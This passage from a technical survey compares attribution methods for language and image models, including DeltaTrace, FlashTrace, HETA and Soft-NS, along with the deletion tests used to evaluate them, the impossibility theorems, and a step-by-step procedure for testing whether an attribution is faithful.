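| Follow variables, average of four tasks | 77% | 88% | 0.127 | 0.113 |
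| HotpotQA | 75% | 85% | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | – | – | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | – | – | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had higher recall than FlashTrace throughout, but FlashTrace had better deletion scores on all three tasks with several keys, so the more plausible maps were not always the more faithful ones. AttnLRP did slightly better than DeltaTrace on HotpotQA, at 88%, a difference of one question out of 48.

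The deletion test suits DeltaTrace better than FlashTrace. It masks tokens the same way DeltaTrace does and measures the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, which is the number DeltaTrace divides among tokens. FlashTrace starts from the answer and gives more weight to the reasoning tokens that mattered for it. Nguyen's rule is that a test should use the same score as the attribution, and the deletion test comes closer to this for DeltaTrace.

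The results for older methods also depend heavily on the set-up. On the variable task with two links per chain, AttnLRP found 21% of the relevant tokens in Pan and colleagues' experiment but 83% in Liang and colleagues', while FlashTrace found 70% and 72%. Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens on this task and ranked only tokens from the body of the text. Differences in these choices probably account for most of the gap between AttnLRP's two scores, so FlashTrace's original lead on this task looks less impressive.

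DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace with one extra pass (11.4 seconds versus 12.2 for 16 examples) and used slightly less memory. It also works on models that replace some attention layers with a recurrent memory. On one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, it found all the supporting facts for 96% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

The method needs complete access to the model because it requires a rule for every internal operation. A user who can see only the model's probabilities can still calculate the total difference from two runs, but needs many more runs to divide it among the tokens.

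### Second-order effects

A gradient can be zero even when removing a word would change the output, for example where the output curve is flat at the current input but bends further away. HETA, which Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, adds a measure of this curvature. The score of token i is

score = Mᵢ · ( ½ · Sᵢ + ½ · Iᵢ )

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention flowing to the target. Sᵢ estimates the curvature from the second derivatives of the target's log probability, and Iᵢ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. All three are zero or positive, so the score doesn't show whether a token supported the output or opposed it.

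HETA was far ahead of its rivals on some measures in the paper, but only slightly ahead in ordinary deletion and insertion tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested it on reasoning questions about pictures. In the insertion test, where higher is better, HETA scored 0.684 and FlashTrace 0.694 on the MMStar dataset. On the VisualPuzzles dataset, HETA scored 0.565 and FlashTrace 0.550, while simply combining the attention weights across layers scored 0.622.

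The curvature also takes time to compute. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds per 1,000 examples at 512 tokens and, oddly, the same time at 1,024. At 2,048 tokens, the time rose to 1,230 seconds, about 1.2 seconds per example. Each example explains a single token, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained, so explaining a trace of 5,000 tokens would take at least 1.7 hours. A faster approximation cuts the time by about half.

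| Method | Access | What it explains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE with leave-one-out | Probabilities of a fixed text | The answer, including influence through the trace | One run per unit |
| AttriCoT | Probabilities of a fixed text | Every step, from all earlier units | One run per unit |
| FlashTrace | Attention and internal vectors | The answer, including influence through the trace | Under 20 seconds for a 5,000-token target |
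| DeltaTrace | Every internal operation | Usually the whole response | Two runs and one backward pass |
| HETA | Gradients and attention | One token at a time | About 1.2 seconds per token with a 2,048-token context |

### Letting the model reason again

All five methods keep the words of the trace fixed, so they can't show what the model would have written if a sentence were removed from the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes a train's departure time, 9:00, and the trace includes the calculated arrival time, 11:30. The answer may stay likely after the departure time is removed from the prompt, but a model writing a new trace without it couldn't calculate the arrival time.

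To measure this effect, a user has to regenerate the trace. The final answer is often a number or a name, so the scalarizer can be simple, such as the share of new answers that match the original. This works even if the provider hides the trace. But with ten traces each for a five-sentence question and its five shortened versions, the model would have to generate 60 traces. At 5,000 tokens per trace, that is 300,000 tokens, whereas re-scoring the original response takes only six runs.

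The two approaches can also legitimately disagree when a question contains redundant information. If it gives both the arrival time and the information needed to calculate it, including the departure time, a model can use either one when the other is removed. Regenerating would then give the departure time a score near zero, even if the original trace used it.

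## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Most of the comparisons in the previous sections use deletion tests. Suppose a method selects eight of an article's 40 sentences. Removing them lowers the average log probability of the summary by 0.9, while removing eight random sentences lowers it by 0.3. For this article, this model and this way of removing text, the method has found sentences that matter more than most.

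The curve depends only on how the attribution ranks the units, not on the size of its scores. The test also doesn't show that all eight sentences matter, since one of them may account for the whole effect.

For images, which attribution method scores best can depend on how many pixels the tester removes. In a comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients made the network's output fall fastest at first, but the output then levelled off.

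Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, test an explanation by removing pixels in order of their rank, once from the lowest and once from the highest. If the explanation is faithful, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first should preserve the prediction for as long as possible, and removing the highest-ranked first should destroy it quickly. The score is the average class probability in the first case minus the average in the second, so averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.4. They prefer this difference because either average alone can rank explanation methods differently when the colour that replaces the removed pixels changes, for example from the average colour to a random one.

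They used it to compare more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 images, which took close to a billion model runs. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points, for 400 perturbations per image.

| How the method chose its perturbations | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, each region hidden half the time | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Mostly with very few or nearly all regions hidden | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

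The three formulas differ by about 2 points within each row, while changing the perturbations lowers each formula's score by 5 to 8.5 points. Kernel SHAP normally uses perturbations like those in the lower row. When LIME beats SHAP in a test, the difference may therefore come mainly from how the two methods sample perturbations rather than from their formulas.

### Inputs the model has never seen

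Covering part of a photograph of a dog with grey squares may lower the model's confidence because the dog is hidden or because photographs don't normally contain grey squares. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise in a comparison of attribution methods to show that both causes contribute to the drop. Comparing with random pixels doesn't fully separate the two causes. Removing random pixels leaves speckle all over the picture, while removing the top-ranked pixels often leaves one large hole, and a network may react differently to each. A fairer comparison would remove a region of the same shape from another part of the picture.

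Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built this concern into a definition. They call an attribution faithful, for a given model and a given family of changes to it or its input, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included changes of this kind or explicitly prepared the model for them.

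In symbols, agreement means

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the measured change in the output's logit, Δℓ̂ is the change that the scores predict, and ξ is the tolerance. If the scores predict a fall of 2.0 and the logit falls by 1.7, the attribution passes at a tolerance of 0.5. This is stricter than a deletion curve because the size of the scores counts. But if the model never met a text with such a gap during training, the measured 1.7 may itself be misleading.

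Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to identify problems with existing methods. Gradients tend to fail the agreement condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while users usually care about the effect of removing a whole word. Occlusion and SHAP tend to fail the validity condition because they often replace words with zeros or random tokens.

The researchers work at Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable, and the definition suits their own product. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens in texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, so a text with masked words resembles its training data. For an ordinary model, validity is probably a matter of degree. A news article missing one sentence still looks like a news article, and a language model's training data presumably included many texts like it, but an article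 missing every second word is much stranger.

Testers can reduce the problem by removing whole sentences, or by swapping a passage for an unrelated one of similar length. For images, they can fill the gap with inpainting, which predicts the missing pixels from those around them. But inpainting may restore what was removed, such as a dog's body when its head is still visible.

### Tests of unequal difficulty

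Even a natural-looking replacement can hide more from the model when testing one method than when testing another. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than painting every segment the same colour, and that the difference grew with the number of segments. Small segments are nearly uniform, so filling them with their average colour changes them little. A method that uses 200 small segments could therefore look less faithful than one that uses 20 large ones, even if both highlight the same object.

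Two measures for language models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, had a similar flaw. They offer a gentler alternative to removing tokens in order of rank. Both treat a token's score, which must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS, for sufficiency, keeps each token with that probability and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. Soft-NC, for comprehensiveness, does the opposite and removes each token with that probability. The measures are

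Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D(keep)) / D₀

Soft-NC = D(remove) / D₀

where D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much the probabilities for the next token have changed, and D₀ is the distance when every token is blank. Suppose blanking everything gives a distance of 0.8. If keeping the high-scoring tokens gives 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If removing them gives 0.4, Soft-NC is 0.5. Higher is better for both.

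Suppose methods A and B score the same 100 tokens, with an average score of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Soft-NS keeps about 70 tokens for A and 20 for B, so A's version preserves far more of the original text. Soft-NC removes about 70 tokens for A and 20 for B, so A's version is more damaged. This gives A an advantage on both metrics, even if it ranks the tokens no better than B.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, published a correction in January. It raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the new average equals a fixed share π:

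(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and a target of π = 0.5, the power is about 2.25 and the new scores are 0.79 and 0.21. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same number of tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The table shows why the correction matters. It gives some of the original Soft-NS results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews from IMDb.

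| Method | Average tokens kept | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing, which blanks tokens inside the model | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second out of eight, mainly because they kept the most tokens. After the correction they came last, while attention and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom two places to the top two.

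Across five datasets and two models, no method clearly led on the corrected Soft-NS. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models, but for one of them the margin was only 0.520 to 0.517. Random scores beat at least two real methods on that measure for each model. Most methods beat random scores only at shares above about one half. At equal difficulty, some of these attributions are therefore hard to tell from noise. However, Huang and Chan point out that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike any natural text.

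An ordinary deletion test can avoid the imbalance more simply by removing the same number of tokens, or the same image area, for every method.

### Answers the model already knows

Suppose someone gives a language model the documentation for pandas, a Python library, and asks whether version 1.x supports the command df.append(). One sentence in the documentation says that it does, and the model answers correctly. If the model had already learned this in training, removing the sentence would hardly change the answer, and the sentence would get a score near zero, just as an irrelevant sentence would.

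Trinh, Zhu and Szyller's experiment in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026) starts from this example. They fine-tuned three language models on cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version. The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the documents used for fine-tuning and three from documents kept out of it.

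The researchers applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, which searches long contexts with scores similar to leave-one-out. Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Their overlap with the original rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, but the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

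Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage's attribution should stay the same whether or not the model has learned the same facts. That is too strict for a method that aims to measure the effect of removal. If the fine-tuned model can answer without the passage, a low score correctly reflects the effect of removing it, but isn't evidence that the passage doesn't support the answer. Some of the change in the rankings might also come from fine-tuning itself, since the two versions are different models. The failure to identify the source is harder to dismiss, because it means a user can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or merely unnecessary.

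A simple precaution is to re-score the answer without any document. If its log probability is −0.2 with the document and −0.3 without it, the whole document changed the score by only 0.1, so ranking its sentences is of little use, even if the map highlights some of them strongly.

The tests by Rezaee and colleagues seem to show the same effect. Their surrogate selects the facts in a prompt that influenced a chosen sentence of a biography. To test a selection, they ask the model to write a new biography from the selected facts alone and another from the remaining facts, then measure how well each preserves the chosen sentence:

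gap = retention with only the selected facts − retention without them

With Llama-3.1-8B and an entailment score, retention was 0.62 with only the selected facts and 0.51 without them. The researchers attribute the high second figure to the model's memory. It may also be high because their entailment score ignores the "neutral" verdict and compares only entailment with contradiction, so a biography that never mentions the fact could score around 0.5.

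The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. Suppose retention equals the share of facts in the prompt, so that no fact matters more than another. Selecting 20% of the facts then gives a gap of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and selecting 80% gives +0.6. Random selection had a gap of −0.24 in the experiment, but it was designed to select few facts, which may explain part of that poor result.

### A test that repeats the method

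A method that calculates its scores from log probabilities has an advantage in tests that measure log probabilities. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models on all three standard datasets. LDS uses the same kind of random removals as ContextCite, and leave-one-out has a similar advantage on the top-1 log-probability drop.

On the cybersecurity questions, they instead measured how much accuracy recovered with only the top passages and how much it fell without them. TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons, although it had rarely led on the other measures. The questions were also different, so the change of measure may not fully explain its higher ranking.

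Rezaee and colleagues provide a cleaner example because they scored the same methods on the same biography task in three ways. The table shows the gap for Llama-3.1-8B.

| How the method selects facts | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
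| Asking Llama to score the facts | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Matching similar wording does not test what changes the model's output. It had the largest gap by log likelihood and one of the smallest by entailment, probably because facts that share words with a sentence make those exact words likely. Rezaee and colleagues regard entailment as the best standard and warn that token-level tests are circular for methods that use the same token probabilities. Entailment is also the measure on which their own method comes closest to LIME.

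Nguyen's rule, from the discussion of reasoning traces, was that a test should use the same score as the attribution. Such a test shows whether the method explained that score correctly. A user can follow this rule and still run a second test with a different score, to check whether the conclusion depends on how they measured the output. For an attribution based on the log probability of a fixed summary, a good second test would let the model write new summaries and check whether a particular fact survives. If the attribution passes only the test with log probability, it may still be right about log probability, but a user shouldn't rely on it to predict which facts the summary would lose.

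### What the impossibility theorem proves

A deletion test evaluates one attribution at a time. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone could infer from an attribution in general. Their result covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
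- Linearity: if the model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

For such an additive model, the two properties fix the score of feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This score depends on the function's values at xⱼ and at the baseline, but not on whether the function is rising or falling near xⱼ. Suppose the feature is now 1, the baseline is 0, and the output at the baseline is 0. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, model A's output rises steadily to 1, and it keeps rising beyond that. Model B's output rises to 2 when the feature is 0.5, falls to 1 when the feature is 1, and keeps falling. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but increasing it further would raise A's output and lower B's. Model C's output rises to 1 when the feature is 0.5 and falls back to 0 when the feature is 1, so the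 score is 0 even though the output is sensitive to the feature.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A rule that looks only at the attribution can't distinguish between two behaviours better than guessing:

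specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The rates at which a rule detects falling functions and recognises rising ones are both guarantees for the worst model in the class. If a rule is guaranteed to detect at least 90% of falling functions, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 10% of rising ones. A coin flip achieves 50% for each.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because real models are not chosen to be the worst case. For a family of simple one-feature models, they proved that the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the function between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and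 LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so their results may not apply to large regions.

The scores are still correct. In models A and B, the feature did raise the output by 1 compared with the baseline. As in the El Niño example, the mistake is to use such a score to decide what to change next. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes.

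Most attributions for text fall outside the theorem for another reason. A sentence is either present or missing, so it has no continuous neighbourhood. But these attributions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model answers "yes" when given either of two sentences alone. It answers "no" when given neither, and also when given both, because they contradict each other. Each sentence raises the chance of "yes" when it is added first and lowers it by the same amount when it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0, even though removing either sentence when both are present would change the answer.

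Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the practical question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a user can remove a paragraph from the input and generate a few summaries to see whether they change. This may need fewer runs than a full attribution.

Another limit concerns features that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean language, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on different members of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking has to order the pair differently for each model. A ranking that stays the same for both must therefore misdescribe one of them or leave the pair unranked. Someone explaining a single fixed model can give up stability, but shouldn't expect the ranking to survive retraining.

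### When methods agree

A natural way to check an attribution is to compare its map with another method's, though the two often differ. Krishna and colleagues, who called this the disagreement problem, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, as Sarpong and Commey report.

Agreement is weak evidence too. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, published in October, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested faithfulness directly on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it read film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, and trained a small neural network to predict from these features whether a review was positive. They explained the network's predictions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they intervened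 on 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effects.

Part of this gap comes from the design, because the attributions explained the small network while the interventions changed GPT-2. An attribution could describe the small network perfectly and still fail to predict the effects of the interventions if GPT-2 uses the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up because people usually want to know about the language model. The low correlations are therefore consistent with SHAP being faithful to its target score. They show that three methods can share a target score that is a poor guide to the question someone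 wants answered, in which case agreement between the methods doesn't help answer it.

In the same experiment, when the researchers replaced the small neural network with a linear classifier, the three methods became mathematically identical, so their perfect agreement was a check on the code and not independent evidence. LIME and Kernel SHAP are also closely related, so a user who wants an independent check should change the target score or the way of removing units as well as the formula.

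### Planted causes, human labels and interventions

Three kinds of evidence can help to judge an attribution, and each leaves out something that another supplies.

| Evidence | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | Whether the method finds a cause the researcher built in | The model may behave differently on natural inputs |
| Human labels | Whether the map matches people's expectations | The model may rely on something unexpected |
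| Intervention | Whether changing a unit changes the output | The changed input may be unnatural |

Tests with planted causes are most informative when a method fails. Delaunay's code words showed that leave-one-out misses redundant cues, and the images with an irrelevant half showed that some maps highlight pixels that can't matter. These tests only work if the model has learned the planted rule, so the tester should check that first. A method that succeeds on a simple rule may still fail on a long article.

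Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional clause to neutral sentences or deleted the only emotional word from others, then checked whether the attributions picked out the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. These results come from one small model and one task, but they are a reason to test a method on missing as well as added information.

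Human labels are easy to reuse and can catch an obviously broken method, but they can't establish faithfulness, as the newsgroup classifier showed. A faithful explanation also isn't necessarily useful. Pihlgren and Främling point out that nobody knows whether a good result in their two-way deletion test makes a map more helpful to people.

Of the three tests, only interventions measure what the model does with the actual input, so they should normally settle whether an explanation is faithful. The other two are most useful for checking whether the intervention itself can be trusted.

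### A test procedure

The following procedure is for an answer based on a document of 40 sentences, with probability access to the model.

1. Before looking at the map, write down the question, the target score, the units and what will replace a missing unit. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices like these.

2. Re-score the answer with the full document and with no document. If the difference is small, stop, because the document had little effect on this answer.

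3. Remove the eight highest-ranked sentences and re-score. Do the same for the eight lowest-ranked and for 19 random sets of similar total length. If the attribution were no better than chance, its top set would have the largest effect of the 20 only once in 20 tries. For a picture, use regions of equal area and, if possible, similar shape.

4. Repeat step 3 with another replacement, such as unrelated sentences in place of deleted ones, or inpainting in place of grey. Steps 2 to 4 take 44 runs in total. If the result changes, the test is probably measuring the model's reaction to the replacement.

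5. Let the model write new answers for the same perturbed documents and compare them with the original by a different score, such as entailment or the presence of one fact. Generate several answers from the full document as well, to see how much they vary without any perturbation.

6. Remove all the sentences with scores near zero at once. If the answer changes, some of them probably contain the same fact and concealed one another's effect. Test the likely pairs separately.

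7. Add a sentence with an invented fact that the model can't have learned, ask a question that depends on it, and run the attribution method again. The sentence should come first. Then add a second sentence with the same fact in different words and check whether both still receive credit.

8. Publish the results that failed along with those that succeeded, and limit the claim to what passed. If the top sentences beat the random sets on log probability but not on entailment, the attribution explains the wording of the answer better than its content.
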